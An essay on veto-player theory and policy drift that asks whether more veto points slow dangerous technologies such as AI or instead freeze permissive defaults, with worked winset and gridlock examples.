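# Do more veto points slow dangerous technology or entrench permissive defaults?

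## Veto points, defaults and the two rival claims

Most decisions about a dangerous technology go through several steps, and at many of them somebody can block the decision. In the United States, a company that wants to build a nuclear power station needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency for reactor safety, and usually several state and local permits. If one of these bodies refuses and the refusal stands, the reactor does not run. An industrial chemical that was already on the market when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 is in nearly the opposite position. Companies may keep selling it until the Environmental Protection Agency writes a restriction and defends it against anyone who sues. Many people can block that restriction, which leaves the chemical on sale.

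Many veto points in a government therefore seem to hold back one technology and shelter another. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether such governments are cautious or merely stuck, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken up both sides.

### Veto players and veto points

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before existing policy can change. A lobby that can make trouble for a bill does not qualify, because its agreement is not required. A veto point is a stage in a decision at which someone can stop a proposal. Every veto player occupies at least one veto point, but many veto points belong to people whose agreement is not strictly required.

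The path of a federal bill in the United States shows the difference between veto points and veto players. A Wilson Center paper on American policy-making lists the stages: subcommittees in the House and the Senate, a majority on the floor of each chamber, possibly a supermajority in the Senate, a conference committee that reconciles the two versions, and the president's assent. All of these are veto points. Yet Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts only three veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. A House committee can block a bill, but its agreement is not required, because a majority of the House can sign a petition to bring the bill out of committee. Even the president's agreement is not required if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

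Senators who oppose a bill can prolong debate on it indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. Since 1975, ending debate has taken three fifths of the Senate, or sixty votes, so forty-one senators can stop most bills that the other fifty-nine support (certain budget bills are exempt). Tsebelis treats this rule as one that makes Senate approval harder to get, and does not count the minority as a fourth veto player. Because the minority party usually holds more than forty seats, a significant bill tends to need votes from both parties even when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency.

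Courts are the last veto point. Judges can strike down a statute after the president has signed it, and they can set aside an agency's regulation even when the statute behind it is valid. Tsebelis left courts out of the basic count because not every country lets judges review laws. They matter a good deal for technology because agencies write much of the detailed law and companies have the money to challenge it.

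The idea of the veto point owes much to *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut 1990), which compared Switzerland, France and Sweden. Leading private practitioners in all three countries opposed the spread of government into health insurance. By 1970 Swiss politicians had tried many times to enact national health insurance and failed, French politicians had passed it along with controls on fees, and the Swedes had gone on to put every hospital doctor on a salary. The strength of the profession does not explain these differences. Swedish doctors lost the most, even though well over ninety per cent of them belonged to a single association and their scarcity ought to have given them more bargaining power than Swiss doctors. In 1959 Sweden had one doctor for every 1,120 inhabitants, against one for every 710 in Switzerland.

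Sweden, France and Switzerland differed in where opponents could overturn a government's decision. A Swedish cabinet with a secure parliamentary majority could be fairly confident that its decisions would stand, whereas the unstable majorities of the French Fourth Republic let interest groups win concessions in parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum. Immergut concluded that vetoes are a property of political systems, not of groups in society. If that is right, an industry's power to block a rule depends less on its size than on whether it can intervene at some stage of the decision.

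Tsebelis generalised the idea to cover any government. He argued in his 1995 article that the potential for policy change falls as the number of veto players increases, as their views move apart, and as the members within each of them agree more closely. In his 2002 book, *Veto Players*, he tested propositions of this kind on data from advanced industrialised countries and on European Union legislation. The theory depends on which policies every veto player would prefer to the existing one (the winset) and which existing policies no proposal can replace (the core).

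### Defaults, and what a veto is a veto over

Whether a government with many veto players will be strict or lax depends on the default, or status quo, which is what the law allows or forbids if nobody manages to change it. A permissive default, like the old chemical's, lets people use a product until someone succeeds in restricting it, while a restrictive default, like the reactor's, forbids use until someone grants permission.

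Laws often mix the two. In the United States, a company needs approval to sell a new medicine, but doctors may then prescribe it for uses the regulator never examined. A country can also move between the two forms. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describe American political and industry leaders as moving back and forth between industry self-regulation and strict approval before powerful AI systems can be widely deployed.

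The effect of a veto also depends on what it can stop. A veto over a product can stop a particular reactor, medicine or data centre, while a veto over a rule can stop a change in the law that governs all such products. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a February 2026 statement from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed the Denver mayor's decision to announce a halt to data centres in the city. The mayor was using a veto over a product. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a halt by federal statute. A senator who filibustered that bill would be using a veto over a rule, which would allow construction to continue, whereas the mayor's veto would stop it.

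The table sets out what happens when one more person or body acquires a veto.

| The new veto covers | Default | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Restrictive | Putting the product into use |
| A rule | Permissive | Restricting the product |
| A rule | Restrictive | Loosening the restriction |

Deadlock can also protect existing rules, as in the last row. This is easy to forget because complaints about deadlock mostly come from people who want new rules. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026) presents the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state AI rules, that is, to displace them with federal ones, as a series of failures. Opponents of the state rules had run into the same obstacles that frustrate supporters of federal regulation.

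One body can hold vetoes of both kinds. A court can veto a product when it hears a neighbour's suit against a reactor licence, and a rule when it hears a manufacturer's suit against a chemical restriction. So a bare count of a country's veto points is not much use for predicting how fast a technology will spread there.

### The claim that many vetoes act as a brake

The more familiar defence of divided power is that it keeps policy stable, which has little to do with technology. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, two political scientists who reject this defence, quote a typical version in *Stalemate State* (The American Prospect, 2010). The former congressman Bill Frenzel called gridlock "a natural gift the framers of our Constitution gave us" because it spares the country a government that nationalises one year and privatises the next. To apply this argument to dangerous technology, one has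 to add that delay is useful and that the technology is what gets delayed.

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to think delay is useful. While a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wanted societies to proceed by small, reversible steps, and wrote in 1992 that such trial and error requires "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". On this view, vetoes slow things down and bring in people who would notice a mistake. But Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how such people would exert influence against more powerful interests. This is a problem for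 the brake claim, since a veto held by a technology's suppliers would hardly slow it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that enforce a set of rules and can fall back on a stricter set when the current one expires. If every state had to approve the rules, any one of them could in effect halt the industry. The paper suggests that this might be welcome, because AI development could then proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders, but adds that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The veto would slow AI development in this case because the default is restrictive, so the chips can do less when states fail to agree.

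In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues for restraint on the grounds that safety research takes time. Where a company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he thinks the law should forbid it to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. This is a case for a restrictive default, but it doesn't depend on having many vetoes. One competent certifier would be enough, and requiring more would need a separate defence. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, also worries that restraint, especially international restraint, may concentrate power.

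Critics of veto points often agree that they slow technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator because it would become a chokepoint where lawyers, media companies and other groups with something to lose could lobby to slow AI down. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) favours dispersed authority because scattered veto points make it harder for anyone to manipulate the system from the centre. Neither paper settles whether scattered veto points would block AI products or AI rules.

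### The claim that many vetoes freeze permissive rules

Hacker and Pierson reply to Frenzel that a law's effects can change even when the legislature is blocked. They call this drift, and it happens when the economy changes and the statute is not updated. For instance, inflation reduces the real value of the federal minimum wage unless Congress raises it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, had earlier developed this argument about American social programmes, most of which had resisted open cuts.

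A group that benefits from an outdated law can keep its advantage by blocking updates, without having to win a vote for a weaker law. It can do this quietly, at whichever veto point is most convenient. Hacker and Pierson therefore hold that drift favours organised and watchful interests, and those who want government to do less. If the same argument applies to a technology that is permitted by default, each additional veto over rules gives the industry another place to defend its freedom to sell.

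Their essay is advocacy, published a month before the 2010 midterm elections, and it illustrates the mechanism without testing it. They concede that the Obama administration had made "real, if incomplete, progress" on some of the accumulated problems despite the filibuster, so the freeze is not absolute. They also concede that gridlock sometimes protects values they share, though they would press for reform even then. The Wilson Quarterly (2013) points out that the United States has built an extensive regulatory and welfare state despite its many obstacles to legislation, which any strong version of the claim has to account for.

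When a legislature is blocked, decisions may also move to other institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan complain that decades of accumulating veto points have impeded ordinary American policy-making, and that unilateral executive action then looks like the solution. Tsebelis similarly expected judges or bureaucrats to make law where politicians cannot. This complicates both claims, because a president acting alone might restrict a technology or might remove obstacles to it.

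### A conditional answer, and how to test it

Tsebelis declined to say whether stability is good. Whether people like stability depends on whether they like the status quo, which Tsebelis calls a tautology that others forget surprisingly often. This point can support a third position, that the effect of an additional veto depends on the default and on who holds the veto. A new veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones does not change what can pass. Other conditions may also matter. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), a comparison of health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's ability to use veto points depends on how settled relations are among parties and between parties and voters.

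Part of this third position is true by definition. If a law permits a product, adding a body that must approve any change to the law makes the product harder to restrict. It is still unclear how large such effects are, whether restrictive defaults wear away over time as permissive ones are supposed to, and whether vetoes over products and vetoes over rules tend to occur together. A country that divides power over its statutes might well divide power over its building permits too. More veto points would then slow both the technology and the law, and we would need evidence to tell which slowed more.

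Evidence for the brake claim would show that a technology spread more slowly where more bodies had to consent, after accounting for its cost. Cost matters because investors can abandon an expensive technology, such as nuclear reactors, even if no regulator refuses it. The evidence would also need to show that regulators or the public learned of a hazard during the delay and acted on it before the technology became widespread.

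Support for the freeze claim requires cases where restrictions had majority support but failed at an identifiable stage, when the harm was already known and the industry was fighting them at that stage. The claim would be stronger if comparable countries with fewer veto players restricted the same product sooner. The best evidence for the conditional position comes from cases where the political system stays the same but the default differs, either between two products or before and after a change in the law. That position would be hard to defend if governments with many veto players were slow to adopt new technology, or slow to restrict it, whatever the default.

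Comparisons between countries warrant some caution. Tsebelis observed of the many studies comparing Britain with the United States that the two differ in their executives, parties, bureaucracies and courts, so almost any difference in policy has several possible explanations. A missing law is also weak evidence that veto points blocked it, since bills can fail because most legislators do not want them.

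## How veto players hold a rule in place

Political scientists usually work out what a set of veto players can change by drawing policies as points on a line. Here the line measures how strictly the law treats a technology, from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (a complete ban). Each veto player has an ideal point, the level of strictness that player likes best, and prefers policies nearer to it. A player with an ideal point of 30 prefers 35 to 20 and is indifferent between 20 and 40.

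### The winset, the core and the agenda setter

Suppose that three veto players have ideal points of 30, 50 and 70, and that the law now stands at 10, a permissive default. The player at 30 is 20 points away from the default and will accept anything up to 50, which is 20 points away on the other side. The player at 50 will accept anything up to 90, and the player at 70 will accept any tightening at all. A new law needs all three, so it has to fall between 10 and 50. This range is the winset. In general, a player with ideal point *x* who faces a default *d* accepts everything between *d* and 2*x* − *d*, and the winset is the overlap of these ranges. (Indifferent players are assumed to say yes.)

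If the law stands at 40, the player at 30 refuses anything stricter and the other two refuse anything more lenient, so the winset is empty. The winset is empty at every default from 30 to 70, a range called the core.

A winset contains every law that could pass. Which one passes depends on the agenda setter, who chooses the proposal that the others must accept or reject. If the default is 10, the player at 30 would propose 30, while either of the other two would propose 50, the strictest law that the player at 30 would accept. In parliamentary systems the government usually sets the agenda. Tsebelis notes that Congress sets it in the United States, even though the system is called presidential. When President Clinton's health plan reached Congress, the committees considered so many contradictory changes that the plan's backers gave up on it.

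The model assumes that legislators can always keep the existing law. Tsebelis cites data that Herbert Döring collected on 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. In 73 per cent of cases, parliament's final vote was between the bill and the status quo. In the rest, Tsebelis argues, a majority that expected a bad result could still take steps to abort the procedure.

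### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how stable a policy is. When the winset is small, few alternatives can beat the default and all of them are close to it. If legislating takes any effort, the players may leave the default in place.

His first result is that adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because any law that four players would accept is also acceptable to three of them. The winset may stay the same, so a new veto player doesn't always make change harder. Tsebelis's example of the effect of numbers is the Single European Act of 1987. Before it, each member government in practice held a veto in the Council of Ministers. The Act introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. They had also just agreed that they wanted a single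 market, so the voting rule probably wasn't the only cause.

Second, moving veto players apart has a similar effect. If the most lenient player in the example moves from 30 to 20, the winset from a default of 10 shrinks from 10–50 to 10–30, and the core grows from 30–70 to 20–70.

The third result, on cohesion, applies when policy varies along more than one line. On a single line, a chamber that decides by simple majority behaves like its median member, however much the other members disagree. But when legislators are deciding both how strict a rule should be and who should pay to enforce it, different majorities can form, and some will accept changes that a single person at the chamber's centre would refuse. Tsebelis shows that the acceptable changes all lie within a distance *d* + 2*r* of the chamber's centre. Here *d* is the distance from the centre to the default, and *r*, which is usually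 small, measures how far the chamber departs from acting like one person. A more cohesive chamber has a smaller *r* and is harder to move from the default.

Under a supermajority requirement, cohesion has the opposite effect and makes a rule easier to change, because the member whose vote completes the supermajority sits closer to the middle of a cohesive chamber and is easier to win over.

### Veto players who make no difference

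In the example, the player at 50 is redundant. With only the players at 30 and 70, the winset from a default of 10 would still be 10–50 and the core would still be 30–70. Tsebelis says that the outer players "absorb" the one between them. Players prefer a proposal to the default if they are on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If the players at 30 and 70 are both on that side, so is everyone between them. A version of this argument works with any number of issues.

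An election can change whether a formal veto matters. In France, President Mitterrand refused to sign the government ordinances of a right-wing parliamentary majority, which then had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. A president from the majority's own camp would have had the same power but no reason to use it. Similarly, Koger observes in *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* that a cohesive majority party can reduce the American House, Senate and presidency to a single veto. He describes filibustering as a fourth veto, alongside those three.

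### Where an added veto has an effect

Adding a player outside the range of the existing ones can matter a lot, but only for some defaults. The table shows the effect of adding a lenient player at 15, and then a strict one at 85, to the original three.

| Veto players | Winset from a default of 10 | Winset from a default of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70 | 10 to 50 | 50 to 90 |
| 15, 30, 50, 70 | 10 to 20 | 50 to 90 |
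| 30, 50, 70, 85 | 10 to 50 | 80 to 90 |

The player at 15 blocks most of the possible tightening from a permissive default of 10. From a restrictive default of 90, the same player adds no obstacle, because any loosening that the player at 70 would accept also suits the player at 15. The player at 85 protects the restrictive default but not the permissive one. An added veto therefore protects defaults close to the player who holds it, so a count of vetoes that ignores the players' positions leaves out the most important information.

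Giving another player a veto over rules makes a permitted product harder to restrict only if that player is more lenient than everyone who already holds a veto. Giving a veto to a cautious safety agency would not protect a permissive default, though it might well protect a restrictive one.

The new player also enlarges the core. The original three players could have raised a law at 20 to as much as 40, but with the player at 15 present, that law can no longer change. A government that starts from 10 can therefore raise the law once, to 20 at most, and cannot change it again until a player's views change.

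Tsebelis makes the same point about public debt. He expects many veto players to keep deficits high in a country accustomed to high ones, such as Italy, and low in a country accustomed to low ones, such as Switzerland. Some economists had argued instead that divided governments cause budget deficits.

### Pivotal politics in the United States

The filibuster and the presidential veto can make particular members of Congress behave like veto players, even if they hold no special office. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) argued that supermajority procedures make gridlock predictable under both divided and unified government. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel identified the pivotal vote on a bill as the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

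Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the order of moves in lawmaking. The median legislator proposes a bill or accepts the default. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the three fifths needed to end debate, decides whether to end it. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can try to override a veto.

In a simple example, senators' ideal points run evenly along the strictness scale, from 1 for the most lenient senator to 100 for the strictest, and opinion in the House has the same spread. The president is very lenient. Congress needs sixty-seven senators, including the one at 34, to pass a stricter law over a veto. It needs sixty, including the one at 60, to pass a more lenient law, which the president will sign. No law between 34 and 60 can change. This range is called the gridlock interval, which is the core in this setting.

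If a very strict president takes office, the interval moves to 41–67. Congress can now tighten laws that stood between 34 and 41, because that takes only sixty votes. It can no longer loosen laws between 60 and 67. Wikisum's *Krehbiel*, a graduate student's summary of the book, explains presidential honeymoons this way: an election frees a few policies, and Congress changes them quickly until none are left. The changes are usually modest. A law at 36 could rise to 46 at most, because the senator at 41 would refuse anything stricter, although the median senator wants about 50.

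The theory chapter of *Revolving Gridlock* illustrates this kind of calculation with the minimum wage. If President Bush opposed an increase, Democrats in Congress would water down their bill until it could survive a veto.

Some evidence for the theory comes from David Mayhew's 1991 study of major federal laws, which found no significant difference in the number passed under divided and unified government. Tsebelis attributes this to the filibuster, which requires support from both parties in either case. But the result also fits any other theory in which party control matters little.

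### Who the veto players are and what they want

The strictness example works because everyone's ideal point is given in advance. Researchers who study real governments have to discover these points, and Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, doubts that they have done this well. He identifies three difficulties: deciding who really has a veto, measuring what those people want, and showing that different kinds of veto player are comparable.

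Researchers often infer what veto players want from the behaviour they are trying to explain, which makes an explanation easy to find. The British government, for instance, had the power to pass its pension reform as planned, but made concessions when opposition grew. In a comparative study of pensions, Giuliano Bonoli kept the veto player explanation by treating parts of the British executive as separate players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may simply have learned that the original plan would do them more political damage than they had thought. Statistical studies have a similar weakness because published indices include anywhere from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently, so at least one index is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain.

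Courts are especially hard to classify. Tsebelis expects the other veto players to absorb judges in most cases, because politicians choose judges whose views they know. Ganghof replies that politicians and judges may share broad aims but still want different laws. German parties and constitutional judges all accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But parties weigh this principle against revenue and votes, while the Constitutional Court has to find a legally defensible position, so it became an important veto player on tax.

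Veto players' preferences can also change. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found that, after the American tax reform of 1986, countries with more than one veto player cut their tax rates by less. Yet Labor governments in Australia and New Zealand, which did not in principle favour tax cuts for the rich, cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did. Ganghof thinks that finance ministers everywhere had changed their minds about which tax rates were workable. If so, the views of veto players within each country probably converged too, and their number stopped mattering. Australia made its large cuts even though its Senate could have vetoed them. A serious accident might similarly bring veto players closer together on the rules for a technology.

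Tsebelis tested his theory on labour laws in European democracies and found that the most ideologically diverse governments passed about one law fewer, on average, than single-party governments. Ganghof points out that the result is not statistically significant if four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, are left out. Three of the four lasted a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws. He also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory, because Tsebelis could have blamed a failure on the crude left–right scores he used to measure what parties wanted.

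Two further assumptions affect how much a veto can block. The model leaves out side payments, so the player at 15 cannot accept a stricter safety rule in exchange for something else, such as a tax credit. With such bargains, even a large group of veto players may agree on a change. The model also assumes that a player accepts any improvement, however small. An opposition party may refuse one if it expects voters to reward the government for getting something done. Ganghof measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", the largest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the default. In the standard model the ratio is one. If the player at 30 has a ratio of 0.6 and the default is 10, that player accepts only laws within 12 points of 30, and the winset shrinks from 10–50 to 18–42.

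Ganghof concludes that veto player theory may be better seen as a coherent framework than as something a statistical test could refute. I think this is right, so a case study can show that a veto held a rule in place only if it has evidence of what the blocker wanted other than the blocking itself.

### Vetoes and the quality of proposals

So far the possible laws have been fixed in advance. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts 2025) studies what happens when people have to put work into writing them. A proposal in the model has a position on the line and a quality, meaning features that everyone values, such as lower costs or competent administration. The people who write a proposal must do the work of raising its quality in advance, whether or not it passes. Each player's benefit from a law is the law's quality minus the square of the distance between its position and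 that player's ideal point.

A high-quality proposal can replace a law inside the core, where veto players would otherwise block any change. If the law is at 20 and the most lenient veto player prefers 15, nothing stricter can pass in the ordinary model, which leaves out quality. When quality counts, a proposal at 30 can pass if it offers 200 units of quality, enough to compensate that player for the increase in squared distance (15² − 5² = 200). A proposal at 50 would need 1,200 units.

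Suppose only one group, with an ideal point of 95, can write proposals, and each unit of quality costs it 4. The group's best target is a weighted average of its own ideal point and the veto player's, with a weight of one quarter on its own. That average is 35, and a proposal there requires 375 units of quality.

A veto can benefit a centrist at 50 who would otherwise decide alone, even though it restricts the centrist's own choices. With no veto players, the group would propose a law at about 61, with just enough quality to leave the centrist no better off than with a plain law at 50, a benefit of zero. With the player at 15, the centrist gets 375 − 15² = 150. This gain depends on the default. If the law had started at 30, the group would have needed only 175 units of quality to reach 35, and the centrist would have got −50. If it had started at 40, the group would have proposed nothing.

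The veto in this example also makes the new law much more lenient, at 35 instead of 61. People who fear the technology might not think better drafting makes up for that. Hirsch and Shotts say they use the centrist's benefit to predict which procedures centrists will support, not to measure social welfare.

*Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts 2015), which presents an earlier version of the model, shows that a single veto player can help the centrist only by opposing the direction in which the policy's author wants to move. A veto player who leans the same way as the author protects defaults that the author likes and never demands better work.

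The 2025 version has two competing authors, one on each side. Very moderate veto players weaken the competition between them, and very extreme ones can stop both from writing anything. When the veto players are between these extremes, the side that likes the default tends to stop writing proposals while the other side continues. If the model applies to technology, companies content with a permissive default have little reason to draft a good alternative, and most of the serious proposals will come from their opponents. The centrist can still benefit, provided the default is far from the centre and the opponents have the resources to write proposals.

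Hirsch and Shotts find a similar sequence in the Senate since the 1970s. Members of both parties once developed serious proposals in committee. Later the majority did most of the drafting while the minority obstructed. Now major changes mostly pass in emergencies or through budget procedures that need only a simple majority. Over the same period, the senators pivotal to a filibuster moved apart faster than the two parties' median members, as the theory requires. The match is loose because much else changed in the Senate during those decades. Congress also cut back its policy staff and research agencies, which would make good proposals harder to write under any voting rule.

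## What happens when the technology changes and the law does not

Policy drift occurs when a law's effect changes although its wording does not. Suppose a law requires a licence for every machine above a certain power, and engineers then learn to get the same performance from less powerful machines. Fewer machines now need a licence, even though nobody has amended the law.

### Policy drift

One of Hacker's examples of drift began in 1974, when Congress passed a law on employee benefits. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. At the time, independent insurers ran most plans and pooled the risks of many firms. Companies then rushed to set up their own plans, and when states later tried to extend health coverage, they could not regulate these plans. After that, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the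 clause, which they did fairly easily.

Drift can also happen by accident, but Hacker and Pierson (2010), in *Winner-Take-All Politics*, use the word only for cases where policymakers know of alternatives but fail to update a policy because of pressure from intense minorities or from people exploiting veto points. An example is the American tax treatment of "carried interest". According to Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, the provision was meant to encourage investment in real estate but became a legal basis for managers of private equity and venture capital funds to pay the lower capital gains rate on their fees.

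The narrower definition is harder to apply because it requires evidence that somebody blocked an update. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) warn that a concept based on hard-to-see inaction sets a high bar for research. A convincing case would identify an outdated law, a workable amendment, and the people who blocked that amendment.

Galvin and Hacker (2020) argue in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that drift is most likely when political polarisation is high, veto points are numerous and binding, and the law has weak provisions for updating itself. Hacker adds that drift also depends on how the law is written. If a law leaves officials or companies plenty of discretion, they can use it for new purposes without amending it. A technology law with exact definitions gives them less discretion, so it is probably more exposed to drift.

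### When the veto players can repair a law

Callander and Krehbiel add drift to Krehbiel's earlier model of pivotal votes. In their model, the outcome equals the policy plus a shock that represents changes in the world, and the players care about the outcome rather than the wording of the policy.

The scale from 0 to 100 now measures how tightly the law restrains a technology in practice. A law initially achieves 50, and the three veto players prefer 30, 50 and 70. If smaller machines then weaken the restraint to 35, no change to the law passes. The player who prefers 30 was 20 points from the outcome and is now 5 points away, so this player blocks any tightening.

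If the outcome falls to 20, repair stops at 40 because the player at 30 will accept nothing higher. Another veto player at 15 would prevent even that repair. The table gives the final outcome for several sizes of shock, assuming the player at 50 makes the proposals.

| Outcome after the technology changes | Final outcome with players at 30, 50, 70 | Final outcome with a further player at 15 |
|---|---|---|
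| 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |

With the original three players, moderate erosion can do more lasting damage than severe erosion, because a law that falls to 30 stays there, while one that falls to 10 returns to 50. An industry that prefers a weak law would do best if the erosion stopped just inside the core.

Drift can also make a law stricter in effect. If machines became larger, more of them would need a licence and the outcome would rise, say to 65. The player at 70 would then block any loosening.

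### Why legislators who cannot agree on a rule can agree to delegate

Callander and Krehbiel's main result is that legislators who are deadlocked over a rule may still agree to let an agency set it, but only if they do so before they know which way the world will change.

In this example, the law is again at 50, and technology will move the outcome by 15 points, to either 35 or 65 with equal probability. In each of two periods, a player loses the square of the distance between the outcome and that player's ideal point. Squaring the distance makes players risk-averse, because a move away from their ideal point hurts them more than an equally large move toward it helps them.

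Without an agency, the player at 30 loses 400 in the first period. The loss in the second period is either 25 or 1,225, which averages 625, so the expected total is 1,025. Suppose an agency with an ideal point of 50 can adjust the rules to keep the outcome at 50. The player at 30 then loses 400 in each period, for a total of 800. The player at 70 faces the same totals, and the player at 50 expects to lose 225 without the agency and nothing with it. All three gain 225 by delegating.

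They couldn't get the same result by promising to amend the law later. If the outcome fell to 35, the player at 30 would be better off than before and would break the promise. If it rose to 65, the player at 70 would do the same. An agency that already has the power to adjust the rules doesn't need their consent. Any one of them can also block an attempt to take that power away, just as any one can block an amendment.

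The legislators will accept an agency only if its ideal point is near the centre. If *l* and *r* are the ideal points of the outermost veto players, *s* is the existing law and *γ* is the size of the shock, the agency's ideal point must lie between *r* − √((*r* − *s*)² + *γ*²/2) and *l* + √((*s* − *l*)² + *γ*²/2). In the example this range is about 47 to 53, and a larger shock would widen it. Adding the player at 15 narrows it only slightly, to about 47 to 52, although the same player can block all repair once the outcome has fallen to 20. An extra lenient veto therefore does much less harm to delegation in advance than to repair afterwards.

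Uncertainty about the direction of change matters here. If everyone knew the outcome would fall by 15, the player at 30 would welcome the fall. The same arithmetic then gives a range of about 42 to 45, so the legislators could agree only on an agency that loosened the rules immediately. After the fall, they could not agree on any agency that would tighten them again. People who want adaptable rules for a new technology therefore have reason to ask for them early, while companies and their critics both fear that the change will go against them.

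Delegation may also come with restrictions. If the median legislator's ideal point is far from the existing law, that legislator often gains by limiting the agency's discretion, which moves the average outcome closer to that point but makes outcomes less steady. A suitable agency could have given all the legislators a steady outcome, so Callander and Krehbiel count this as a waste. Their model leaves out courts. They cite an argument that judges in the United States, Britain and France overrule agencies only as a last resort. Where companies can tie up each adjustment in litigation, an agency will offset less of the shock.

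### Policy decay

Since 1789 Congress has enacted more than 20,000 statutes, and it still passes several hundred in each two-year term. In *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, Callander and Martin (2016) ask why Congress hasn't run out of things to change if every law that enters the gridlock interval stays there. Elections move the interval, but usually not by much, and its movements don't correlate with how much Congress legislates.

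They argue that many laws come to work worse for everyone, which they call decay. In the early twentieth century, for example, cars spread through American cities whose traffic rules had not anticipated them, and drivers killed thousands of children. Nobody wanted this, so everybody could agree to change the rules. Drift, by contrast, hurts some people and helps others. When inflation erodes the minimum wage, low-wage employers gain what their workers lose.

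Callander and Martin give each law a position on a line and a quality that all sides value, much as Hirsch and Shotts do. The quality falls over time. A proposer offers a new law, which a voter with a veto can accept or reject. Suppose the voter's ideal point is 30, the proposer's is 70 and the law stands at 30. Without decay, the voter would reject any move from 30. But if the law is about to lose 100 units of quality, the voter will accept a law as strict as 40 that restores them, because the squared distance from 30 to 40 is 100. After a second loss of 100 units, the proposer can get the law to about 44. After sixteen such losses, it reaches 70 and stays there.

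Shared harm therefore breaks gridlock, but it doesn't guarantee strict regulation of the technology that caused it. The agenda setter decides what the others must concede to end the harm. In this example, the law becomes stricter because the proposer wants strictness. If the proposer's ideal point were 30 and the voter's 70, the same harm would lead to a more lenient law. The traffic rules that followed the deaths favoured drivers over pedestrians.

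In the simplest version of the model, the players repair each loss at once, which Callander and Martin admit is too much lawmaking to be realistic. If proposing a law takes effort, the proposer will wait until the decay is bad enough to justify it. The delay can be longer when the voter sees the decay before the proposer does. In their example, a president whose agencies notice problems early bargains with Congress. Congress doesn't know how bad things are, so it has to guess how large a concession to demand. A president who knows that the damage is still small will refuse, and the damage accumulates.

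The model therefore predicts that a sudden crisis, such as the 2008 financial crash, will bring a quick response, while a harm that builds slowly, such as disease from smoking, will go unanswered for longer. This prediction depends on who is better informed. If the proposer sees the decay first, the voter always accepts the offer and no decay accumulates. The manufacturer of a new technology may well know before either of them, and the model doesn't cover that case.

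Veto players may also reject an improvement because of what they expect to follow. Suppose a new law would move policy partway towards the proposer's ideal point, but would work so well that a veto player prefers it to the present law. A far-sighted veto player may still refuse it, knowing that the proposer will use the law's later decay to move policy further. A legislator might likewise oppose a sensible safety law for fear of later amendments.

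Automatic adjustment would avoid some of this bargaining. Congress has indexed Social Security pensions to inflation, for example. But inflation is unusually easy to measure, and legislators can't write a formula for changes they don't foresee. An agency could update the policy instead, but an agenda setter who benefits from decay has a reason to keep the agency weak. Callander and Krehbiel are more hopeful about delegation, partly because legislators in their model face shocks they want to insure against.

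### Whose harm breaks the deadlock

With drift, the law stays the same however much the losers suffer, as long as some veto player is content with the outcome. Callander and Martin even think that the prospect of drift strengthens gridlock, because compromising then means giving up more. With decay, even a small loss can start negotiations. Predicting how a legislature will respond to a technology therefore requires knowing whether any veto player gains from what the outdated law now permits.

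A chemical that saves its makers money but poisons their neighbours produces drift if some veto player sides with the makers. A fault that destroys equipment, frightens customers and injures the public produces something closer to decay, because it also harms the industry. Many technologies probably produce both.

The running example can combine the two models. Suppose that technology has eroded the outcome from 50 to 35 and has also caused a harm that all the players feel. The player at 30 likes the weaker restraint but not the harm. Moving from 35 to 40 raises this player's squared distance from 25 to 100, so the player will accept the move if the new law removes at least 75 units of harm. To accept a return to 50, this player would need the law to remove at least 375 units, and a player at 15 would need it to remove at least 825.

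In this example, the law can still respond to shared harm after another lenient veto player is added, but the harm has to be more than twice as great before the law returns to its original strictness. The delay may be tolerable if the harm is a few injuries, but persuading the last veto player would be of little use after a catastrophe that could not be undone.

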